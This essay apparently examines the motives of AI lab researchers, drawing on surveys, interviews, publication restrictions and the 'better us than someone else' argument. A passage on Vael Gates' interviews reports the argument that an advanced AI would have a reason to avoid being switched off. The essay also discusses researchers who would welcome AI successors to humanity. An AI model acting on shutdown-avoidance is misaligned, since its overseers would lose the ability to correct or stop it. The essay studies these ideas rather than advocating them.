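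Permission to publish also has more to do with recognition than with enjoyment of the problem. The condition closest to curiosity was permission to continue one's postdoctoral research. Offers with this permission paid less too, but the difference was not statistically significant once Stern accounted for the type of employer. He also asked the biologists to rank their offers, and only 16 of the 53 who did so (30%) ranked their best-paid offer first for freedom to choose projects. With an average of 2.5 offers each, around 40% would have done so by chance, so this is only weak evidence of a trade-off between pay and freedom. Stern's evidence that scientists accept lower pay to publish is stronger than his evidence that they accept it to follow their curiosity.

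Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later found wide variation around that average. Their 2014 paper, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price, but more than a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up without extra pay.

In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. The difference between a person's lowest salaries with and without that opportunity is their price for giving up publication. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are less reliable than Stern's real offers, but they give a price for each individual. Respondents wanted to publish for different reasons, such as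 career prospects, funding or the advancement of science, and some regarded publishing as a burden.

If preferences vary this much, a secretive employer may not have to pay extra for secrecy, because it can hire people who don't mind it. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found evidence of this kind of sorting. PhD students who preferred industry cared less about the values of academic science, and more about salary and access to resources, than those who preferred academia.

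In the 2014 study, candidates who thought highly of their ability, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence* concludes that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. Frontier labs seem to have recruited such scientists while disclosing less and less about their main models, perhaps because they can offer salaries and computing power that no university can match.

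None of these studies measures how much salary AI researchers would give up for the freedom to publish. A biologist in 1998 could choose among many employers, nearly all of which allowed publication. Someone who wants to work on the most capable models has only a few possible employers, all of which keep much of their work secret, so leaving for a more open workplace usually means giving up work on those models. Stern's method would suit AI staff, who often hold several offers at once, but nobody seems to have used it to study them. A researcher could ask them about the salary, equity, computing power and publication rights in each offer, and estimate how much of one they give up to get more of another.

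### Publication limits as a test of recognition

The labs' restrictions on publishing provide a rough test of whether researchers work mainly for recognition. If they do, they should object to the restrictions, and those with good alternatives should leave.

Publishing used to matter a great deal to AI researchers in companies. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, a 2016 interview study, found that it was still important to every interviewee in industry, although some at start-ups accepted that it might not be feasible. A few said that a company could delay publication but not prohibit it, and one said their employer paid researchers extra for papers. Researchers criticised Apple for publishing so little, and often took its silence to mean its machine learning work was not very advanced.

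*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had since made its rules stricter, with a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. It became harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or give away valuable techniques. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing research.

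Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, left DeepMind over paper approvals in March 2025 after seven years. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become so difficult that he could no longer do the work he considered most important. His stated reason was safety, as he thinks researchers should share security flaws by default because no single organisation can work out how to fix them all.

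Carlini then joined Anthropic. He understood that the company publishes its safety research but not its methods for training the best models, and he found this acceptable. His resignation is therefore weak evidence about capabilities researchers, who would not be free to publish their work there. But it does illustrate a point from Sauermann and Roach's surveys, that a person can insist on publishing for reasons other than credit.

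Meta's staff also complained. In 2025 the company began requiring additional review of papers from FAIR, its fundamental research lab. According to The Information, this bothered FAIR co-founder Yann LeCun so much that he mused to colleagues about quitting as its chief scientist. A Meta spokesperson quoted in heise online's *FAIR* denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing.

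By November 2025 LeCun was planning to leave. Fortune (2025) reported that he was in early talks to fund a start-up for AI systems that learn from video and spatial data, an approach he had said might take about a decade to mature. That suggests he wanted to pursue his own research direction at least as much as to publish. Former employees told Fortune that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" as Meta gave priority to commercial teams. Meta had also cut about 600 AI positions that October, so some of those who left had no choice.

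The best figures for the wider staff come from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical employees through public information. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But five current and former employees who explained the departures to Nolan did not name those rules as a reason. They named rivals' cash offers, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that were about to go public.

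The leavers' destinations also suggest that publishing was a secondary concern. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined other companies that keep much of their work secret. Some may have secured permission to publish on particular subjects, as Carlini did. But if the freedom to publish had been the main concern, more would probably have chosen universities or more open companies.

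The departures are hard to interpret because DeepMind changed more than its publication rules during these years. It also reorganised much of its research around Gemini, its main commercial model, and a transfer to product work would drive away a curious researcher even if the company published everything. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build products for Google. Around 2023, a critic of the change made a similar complaint to Sifted, recalling that the early premise was research without concern for profit. DeepMind also reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and 13 of the 29 named authors have left since the AlphaFold2 paper appeared.

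Company researchers as a whole still publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, a 2026 study of five AI conferences, found that the share of experimental papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen by 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020 and has since fallen by 14%, which would leave it at around 9.5%. These figures include many companies that don't train frontier models, so publication at the frontier labs may have fallen much further.

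Researchers can also win recognition without papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* concludes that large companies depend less than before on leading conferences for citations and visibility. In a small professional community, people often know who was responsible for an unpublished advance, and a generous offer from a rival lab is also a sign of esteem. The response to the new rules therefore suggests that most frontier staff can do without publishing, but it does not suggest that they have stopped caring what their peers think.

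### The wish to be first

DeepMind employees also complained about Google's poor results in the AI race and wanted it to compete better, which fits the wish to be first. In August 2026, staff told Fortune that delays, departures and a dispute over defence contracts had left people wondering whether Google had lost its way in the race. Gemini 3.5 Pro, a new version of its main model, had missed three release deadlines. Three engineers blamed the company for not prioritising AI coding.

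People may also dislike losing because it could reduce their lab's influence and the value of their shares. To isolate the wish to be first, one would have to ask employees whether they would still mind losing to an equally careful rival if their own pay and jobs were secure.

The most detailed accounts of this motive concern founders. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, described what he called the classic criticism of Hassabis. Critics think he is so consumed with winning, and with being the person who brings AI to the world, that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby considers this typical of successful founders.

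Other episodes in Hassabis's career suggest that his motives were more complicated. Sun, who has read Mallaby's book, told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind's founders at first refused to commercialise their work, even though they were running out of money. After Google bought the company, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to make it independent again. Lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to agree. Google's money and computers were a great advantage in any race, so Hassabis evidently cared about control as well as speed. In August 2026 he announced that he would give up day-to-day management of DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He might have wanted more time for science, or his employer might have wanted someone else to run DeepMind.

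The motives of founders and prizewinners are a poor guide to those of their staff. Hassabis could plausibly hope to be remembered as the person who brought AI to the world. Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, and very few of them could expect that. For most, being first would mean belonging to the winning team. Famous researchers also have money and recognition, so they can follow their curiosity. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left after nearly 13 years and raised $1.1 billion for his own company. A junior engineer unhappy with product work doesn't have that option. Carlini acknowledged that it was a huge privilege to leave an otherwise fantastic job over something he found mildly annoying, and that Anthropic had given him assurances that others might not get.

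### Computing power as a lure and a mark of rank

Access to computing power could attract both curious researchers and ambitious ones, who need chips to compete. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, a 2021 study of moves from universities to industry, argues that some fields of AI now need more data and infrastructure than most universities can provide, which gives academics a reason to join companies.

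There is less evidence that researchers would give up anything for access to computing power. Stern's survey of biologists included a rough equivalent, access to cutting-edge equipment. Job offers with better equipment paid more, not less, and the result did not hold up when he excluded academic jobs. DeepMind has lost researchers even though it has Google's chips, so computing power is not enough to keep everyone. But those who left for Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI still had computing power there, so their moves don't show how much they value it.

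Chips may also be a mark of rank inside a lab. Managers decide whose experiments to run, so colleagues can infer from a large allocation whose ideas the managers trust. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and the labs don't routinely publish how much computing power each researcher receives. Even those figures alone would not show whether a researcher wanted the chips or the status. A more informative test would be to offer someone a choice between a large allocation for a question few colleagues care about and a small role in training the lab's main model. A researcher driven mostly by curiosity might well take the first, while one who wanted recognition would probably take the second.

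### The status of caution

How researchers seek recognition depends on what their peers admire. Sun has written that "doomer", a word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She told 80,000 Hours that many people there see technological progress as the only reliable source of prosperity, and regard anyone who would slow it down as pessimistic and passive, like someone who would have prevented the Industrial Revolution. Sun worries that the label discourages impressionable young people from working on safety.

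Sun thinks the "doomer" label, like vice signalling, matters less inside the AI labs, where many "doomers" work. Some of the scientists behind the field's biggest advances, including Hinton, are among those most worried about AI, which gives technical safety research considerable status. Sun also says that most capabilities researchers care whether their models are aligned, meaning the models do what people intend. If she is right, researchers can win their colleagues' respect by making AI safer as well as by making it more capable.

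Colleagues still might not admire someone who wanted the lab to slow down. Technical safety work rarely requires anyone to stop building. Sun's account is also one observer's impression, and nobody seems to have measured how lab staff rank these kinds of work.

She is more concerned about people outside the labs who worry about AI. In journalism and policy, she says, belief in existential risk from AI can be embarrassing, and colleagues may suspect anyone who holds it of serving the AI companies or their billionaires. Jobs in those fields also pay less and offer a weaker professional community. A person who fears AI and wants their peers' respect may therefore find more of it at a lab than in a job criticising one.

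## Belief that advanced AI will do great good

The good they expected AI to do was probably the reason lab researchers gave most often when Jasmine Sun asked why they were building it. Unlike curiosity or the wish to be first, this motive depends on a forecast. A researcher who came to think AI would do little good, or could do as much good ten years later at half the risk, would have to change plans or admit to another motive.

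### The benefits believers expect

The forecast usually starts with faster science. If AI systems can do a scientist's work, a company can run many copies at once and assign them to problems that too few people now study. Believers expect faster biology to lead to cures, and machine labour to make most goods much cheaper. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a detailed version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggesting that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

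Many people outside the industry share the hope for cures. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. But 64% feared that AI would cause job losses. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that the public and AI experts differ widely in their enthusiasm, although both worry that regulation will not go far enough. The two groups may hope for much the same things but disagree about how likely they are or how much risk they justify.

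### How a large benefit could justify a known risk

The usual justification compares expected values, so that each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Let *p* be the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit if it doesn't. Building AI is then better than never building it if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

At a 5% risk, the benefit has to be more than about 5% of the loss (1/19), and at a 10% risk, more than about 11% (1/9).

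The condition is harder to meet than it looks, although someone who expects AI to end most disease and poverty can easily believe that the benefit is large enough. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the loss includes everyone alive and perhaps everyone who would have lived later, and even a twentieth of that is enormous. Cheaper goods alone might not be enough, because extra income does less for people who are already comfortable. Much longer lives, or benefits that last for many generations, would come closer.

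The comparison also assumes that the only alternative is never to build advanced AI. If narrower systems, such as models designed for drug discovery, could produce most of the cures with little of the danger, then *B* should include only the additional benefit of the more general system. Adding up gains and losses across the whole population also ignores who agreed to take the risk. A patient may reasonably accept a 5% chance of dying in an operation that will probably save their life, but a good average result would not be enough to justify a surgeon performing it on strangers without their consent.

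Accepting the whole argument gives a researcher a reason only to build AI at some point. The case for building it quickly depends on whether the harm from waiting would outweigh the reduction in risk.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would, by a rough calculation, lead to 30 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would still save lives on balance provided it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points. For someone who puts the total risk at 5%, the delay would have to remove about a thirteenth of that risk.

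Nobody knows whether another year of safety research would achieve that. Counting future generations makes delay more attractive, since a delay would only postpone their benefits but extinction would prevent them from living. Unless AI would give old people many more decades, counting years of life instead of lives usually has the same effect, because most people who die of disease are old. But a researcher with a dying parent may give much more weight to the people who can't wait.

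Expected benefits are therefore a stronger reason to build AI at all than to build it fast, because a year's delay would lose only one year of benefits, while abandoning AI would lose them all. A delay could also raise the risk if a less careful developer used the time to take the lead, but that argument about rivals would need its own evidence.

### Published researchers' hopes and fears

AI Impacts' surveys of published AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, are the main source of figures on what the field expects. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run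 effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both. Even among the 68% who were optimistic on balance, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Researchers seem to have become less hopeful since 2016, when the median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20%. The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% that year.

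Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
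| Much faster | 16% |

39% wanted faster progress and 35% wanted slower progress. If the people who answered this question were as hopeful as the whole sample, at least 29 of every 68 net optimists (43%) did not want faster progress. Many researchers evidently believe in AI's benefits without wanting to speed it up.

This question is unusually useful because it assumes that all projects would change speed together, which removes the fear of losing to a rival. Respondents who still wanted more speed must have had some other reason, and expected benefits are an obvious candidate. Curiosity is another, although the question asked about humanity's future, not respondents' own wishes. Respondents were also comparing the options with the pace of October 2023. Someone comfortable with that pace may think that AI has since moved much too fast, or may have become more confident because no catastrophe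 followed.

Researchers can want both faster progress and more caution. In the same survey, 70% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

Thomas Dietterich has complained that some of the survey's questions assume such machines will exist. The question about good and bad outcomes does this, so respondents who consider such machines impossible have to assign probabilities to a world they don't believe in. The examples in the labels may also have influenced answers by suggesting extinction to respondents who would not have thought of it.

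Grace and colleagues partly tested this by asking separate groups three more direct questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answers were 5% or 10%. Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, compared with 38% for the question about overall outcomes. These differences are noticeable but don't change the broad result.

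Answers about timing were much more sensitive to wording. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two seem nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how researchers asked the question. They suggest that AI researchers may be less affected by wording because they are used to working with numbers.

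Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Most answers are therefore closer to first impressions than to convictions people would base a career on. But they still show that a person can work in AI, expect it to do more good than harm, and take the possibility of disaster seriously without having a settled view on how fast it should advance.

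### Expectations inside Anthropic

The most detailed figures on a frontier lab's staff come from Anthropic's own August 2026 comparison of its employees with US adults. It covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to the Korean-language summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for 2030.

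| Measure | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
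| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Sacher and colleagues used Anthropic's economic model to calculate the economic growth implied by each person's answers. Respondents did not forecast growth themselves. According to Park, different beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap.

These figures describe what staff think AI will be able to do, and only indirectly whether they think it will do good. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in each. An employee who expects AI to transform medicine by 2030 may therefore expect it to transform the job market just as quickly.

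Short timelines could still make people more eager to move fast. In the earlier calculation, a year's delay leads to the same number of deaths whether the cures would begin in 2030 or in 2060, but people probably feel those deaths more keenly when they expect a cure within their parents' lifetime. In the Anthropic sample, 91% expected AI to be capable of major discoveries within about four years.

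The sample covers every department, so it includes people in sales and finance as well as capabilities researchers, and Anthropic did not weight the answers to match its workforce. The 1,334 respondents were roughly a quarter of the company's staff, and the rest may have been less interested in the subject. In the public survey, people could say they didn't know, and 12% to 21% did so on some questions, but employees could only choose an answer or skip the question.

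Sacher and colleagues think the two groups experience AI differently because Anthropic's employees build and use it every day. That is plausible, particularly since staff report saving more time on their own tasks. But people who already expected AI to become extremely powerful were also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and a survey conducted at one point in time can't distinguish between the two explanations.

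### Why lab staff and academics disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers directly about this difference. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, including seven current and four former researchers at frontier labs. The interviews were mainly about using AI to automate AI research, which could create a feedback loop where each system helps build a better one.

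Twenty of the 25 researchers named such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants worried that it would amplify other dangers by speeding everything up. The same feedback loop could also bring cures and abundance much sooner, so the most optimistic forecasts depend on it.

Field and colleagues began each interview by asking what motivated the participant's research, but they did not publish the answers. They did report that current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more divided and more often expected major obstacles.

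Participants offered several explanations. A former lab researcher said people inside the labs had watched AI improve over several years and had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Current lab researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of where AI was heading. One thought that in universities, by contrast, raising such ideas could put funding at risk. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion might be considered a crackpot. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs depend on investors, which gives the labs a reason to exaggerate what their technology will do.

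Lab participants also mentioned a selection effect, in which "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs. This could produce a large difference in belief without changing anybody's mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 graduates believe AI will soon transform the world, and that 30% of them join a lab, compared with 10% of the others. The labs would hire 60 believers and 80 others, so believers would make up 43% of the recruits and 16% of the graduates who went elsewhere.

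Joining a lab could also change what people believe. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how Amodei leads his staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". These might persuade people who arrived without strong views, but they might also attract applicants who already share Amodei's. Researchers could find out by surveying people when they apply and again a year or two later, including those the lab rejected.

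AI labs may attract people who fear AI as well as people who are optimistic about it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They joined partly because they thought AI was dangerous. The belief that AI can cure most diseases and the belief that it can kill everybody both assume that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and the same person often holds both. A sceptical academic may hold neither. The labs are therefore likely to contain more people with extreme hopes and more with extreme fears than universities do.

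Each resignation over safety also slightly raises the average hopefulness of the remaining staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026. In November, on the day the company went public, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 demonstrators demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. A handful of such resignations can't change the average much in a company of more than 5,000.

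The interviews with 25 researchers can suggest explanations but can't establish how common any view is. Ten participants came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants, and some of those contacts were made through a training programme for AI safety research. The sample may well contain a higher share of worried people than the labs do. One author developed the interview themes alone, and Claude, an AI system, sorted participants into the categories that Field and colleagues used for several comparisons.

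The divide may also be partly regional. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies focused on applications and wanted to make money, and participants with experience in Europe described more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley. But the researchers Sun met from Chinese labs in 2026 spoke eagerly about building their own replacements. Both accounts are based on a small number of people, and opinions could have changed in the months between them.

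### How researchers respond to arguments about risk

Presenting researchers with a good argument about AI's dangers can help test whether they believe in its benefits mainly because they have never considered those dangers. Vael Gates did something close to this in 2022 in interviews with 97 AI researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to leading conferences. Gates presented the arguments that advanced AI might pursue goals its designers did not intend, and that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. The researchers disagreed about whether these arguments were sound.

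Five or six months later, 51% of respondents said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work. They may have exaggerated both effects to please the interviewer. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, when many researchers were hearing the arguments in detail for the first time. Lab staff in 2026 have almost certainly heard them already, so another conversation would probably change fewer minds.

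The difference between the two figures is the most interesting result. A person can take a new risk seriously and still continue the same research, either because they still expect the benefits to outweigh it or because their beliefs about the future had little influence on their choice of work.

### People for whom it is just a job

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who agreed to answer questions about the future of AI. One OpenAI employee argued in an online discussion that most people don't have strong beliefs about where their work is leading. In this account, staff avoid projects that seem hopeless and like fashionable ones, but they care mainly about their pay, their families, and whether the work and their colleagues are pleasant. The employee compared them with people at Amazon, who presumably have no strong opinions on the future of delivery drones.

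Growth would make this more likely. The employee said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and that groups of recruits from Google or Amazon brought their old companies' cultures. A lab that needs so many people can't easily insist that they all share its view of the future. Nolan found signs of the same problem at Anthropic, where three former employees and two people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

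The OpenAI employee also said that worried people filter themselves out. Many who think AI could destroy humanity refuse to join the company. Others join, find the work stressful or feel sidelined, and leave. In the employee's experience, the company very rarely dismissed people for acting on such fears. Another participant objected that it might not matter much whether anyone planned the filtering, since a company still filters out worried people if its reputation deters them from applying and its culture drives out those who join.

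The comparison with delivery drones is not entirely convincing. Sun found that people in AI commonly fear that their work might end most jobs or kill their families, which a drone engineer has no reason to fear. A lab researcher told Field and colleagues that even coworkers who don't believe in AGI discuss these questions at work. At Anthropic, 91% of respondents expected AI to be capable of Nobel-level discoveries, so few of them can regard their employer as an ordinary software company.

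But people who expect AI to do good don't necessarily work on it for that reason. An employee can say in a survey that they expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery and still have taken the job because it paid well and was close to home. One could distinguish these motives by looking at how employees respond when circumstances change. Those who work at a lab because of the good they expect AI to do should reconsider when their forecast becomes gloomier, while those for whom it is just a job should respond more to a pay cut or a bad manager.

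The account probably fits recent recruits and support staff better than senior capabilities researchers, who could have worked almost anywhere. Many of those senior researchers joined when AGI was seen as an eccentric ambition and the work paid less. As the labs have grown, though, such people must have become a smaller part of the workforce. Some of the many lab employees who did not sign the "Pacing the Frontier" petition may not have cared enough to read it.

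Employees without strong views also affect the pace of AI, because they usually work as fast as their managers ask. In teams made up mostly of such employees, the beliefs of a few leaders have more influence. Amodei's expectations about curing disease could then affect how fast Anthropic does research even if most of the staff never thought about them.

### People who would welcome AI successors

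A few people in AI have a more unusual idea of the good it will do, and would accept, or even prefer, a future in which AI systems replace humans as the most important inhabitants of the world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the method of training AI by reward), argued in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" that succession from humanity to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than fear it. Elon Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first. Musk was by then a critic and later became a competitor, so his account of a private argument is not the best evidence of what Page believes.

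Most people who expect great benefits from AI mean benefits for humans, and they count human extinction as an almost total loss. Someone who thinks AI minds could have lives as valuable as human ones may consider it a much smaller loss. This makes *L* smaller in the inequality above, so a risk that would alarm other researchers becomes acceptable. Such a person might still value safety research, but mainly as a way to make sure that the AI successors were worth having.

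Nobody has good figures on how many researchers would welcome AI successors, only Sun's impression that this view is rare inside the labs. The AI Impacts question about long-run outcomes doesn't measure it, because Grace and colleagues gave human extinction as their example of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents who held the view had no clear way to say so.

Field and colleagues don't report that any of their 25 participants welcomed succession, and in six interviews people worried about humans losing their jobs or relevance. But the interviewers did not ask directly whether participants would welcome it. Even if they had asked a random sample of 25 researchers and none had said yes, the share of all researchers who would welcome succession could still be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level.

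Researchers who think human extinction might be acceptable have a strong reason to keep quiet, because most people would be horrified to hear it. Where vice signalling is in fashion, others might exaggerate the view. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether a future without humans could be as good as one with them, and whether they would accept a higher risk of extinction to bring that future about. The second question is more relevant to the pace of AI, since a person can find the idea philosophically interesting without wanting AI to be developed faster.

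## The argument that someone will build it anyway

The argument that "better us than someone else" should build advanced AI can give a researcher a reason to build it even if they expect it to do more harm than good. This argument depends on forecasts about what other developers will do as well as about the technology, unlike the belief that AI will bring great benefits.

### Four premises

The conclusion that one's own group should take part needs four premises:

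1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not my group does.
2. My group would build it more safely than the others.
3. Taking part gives my group influence over how things turn out.
4. Taking part does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

People who make the argument often state only the claims about inevitability and safety. The effect on the race is easy to overlook, because a new competitor rarely sees how it changes the pace of other people's work.

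The inevitability premise also has a weak reading, that AGI would arrive without a given employee's help, and a strong reading, that nothing could stop it. Only the weak reading matters to an employee deciding whether to resign, and it is probably true of almost any single employee. The strong reading doesn't follow from it. Someone might think that a treaty would prevent AGI for decades and that their own resignation would change nothing.

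### How many researchers think AGI is inevitable

The best figures on the belief in inevitability come from a survey that a team at University College London ran in summer 2024 and reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 43,325 papers dated January 2020 to February 2024 from four AI-related categories of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The papers had 165,226 different authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment.

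The published response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the final analysis covers 4,260, about 4% of those invited. Among those 4,260, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23%, roughly 980 people, worked in industry or government across dozens of countries, so frontier lab staff were probably a very small part of the sample. O'Donovan and colleagues also assume some self-selection.

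*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report on the survey, lists a sense of technological inevitability among its main findings, though only 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Jasmine Sun's interviews suggest that the belief may be more common inside the labs.

Respondents who agreed may have meant different things by AGI, because the team did not define it. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that they also did not have to say when it would arrive, so a person who expects AGI in 2150 could have agreed. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a smaller survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could consistently hold both views, but would then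 have little reason to expect a rival lab to build AGI in the next few years. These answers predate reasoning models, so the belief may well have spread since.

### Inevitability and the wish for speed

Tech Brew reports that 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, while about 40% did not. Those who thought AGI inevitable were significantly more likely to want speed, but many researchers evidently think AGI is coming and would prefer not to hurry. Even if everyone who wanted speed was among the 51% who thought AGI inevitable, at least 43% of that group did not want it.

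The link between believing AGI is inevitable and wanting fast development doesn't show that the belief causes the wish. People who thought AGI was inevitable also saw more benefits in AI relative to its risks, and this optimism could explain both answers. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers are optimists, and that 400 of the optimists and 100 of the others think AGI is inevitable. Suppose also that 40% of the optimists and 20% of the others want fast development, whether or not they think AGI is inevitable. Then 36% of those who think AGI is inevitable would want fast development, compared with 24% of the rest.

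Of the 500 people who think AGI is inevitable, 180 (36%) would want speed, made up of 160 optimists and 20 others. Of the 500 who don't, 120 (24%) would want it, made up of 40 optimists and 80 others. A survey would find a 12-point gap even though the belief that AGI is inevitable led nobody to want speed.

A person's view of how powerful AI will become could have a similar effect. When the team asked respondents for their biggest worry, those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may see AGI as harder to avoid, its benefits as larger and its dangers as more real.

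The wish for speed could also lead to the belief that AGI is inevitable. A researcher who wants AI soon, or who has already taken a job building it, may find it comforting to think that nobody could have stopped it. An experiment could help separate these explanations by showing a random half of participants good evidence that governments could verify a limit on AI training, then asking everyone how inevitable AGI is and how fast they want it to come. If the evidence weakened both the belief and the wish for speed, that would support the view that the belief contributes to the wish.

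### The emails behind OpenAI

Sam Altman made this argument to Elon Musk in the correspondence that led to OpenAI. In an email on 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

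Altman proposed a project inside Y Combinator, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would receive "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would govern the technology and decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. In a November email that OpenAI has since published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

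In the May email, Altman states outright that AI will be built anyway, but he gives no reason to think that Google would be careless. He also doesn't ask whether a second well-funded lab would make Google hurry. He was trying to win over Musk, who was rich and feared AI, so he may have chosen the argument because it would persuade him.

Musk gave the missing reason in April 2026, when he testified that OpenAI exists because of his argument with Google's Larry Page, who he thought was not taking the risks seriously (Fortune, 2026). His testimony is weaker evidence than the emails because it concerns a conversation from more than ten years earlier.

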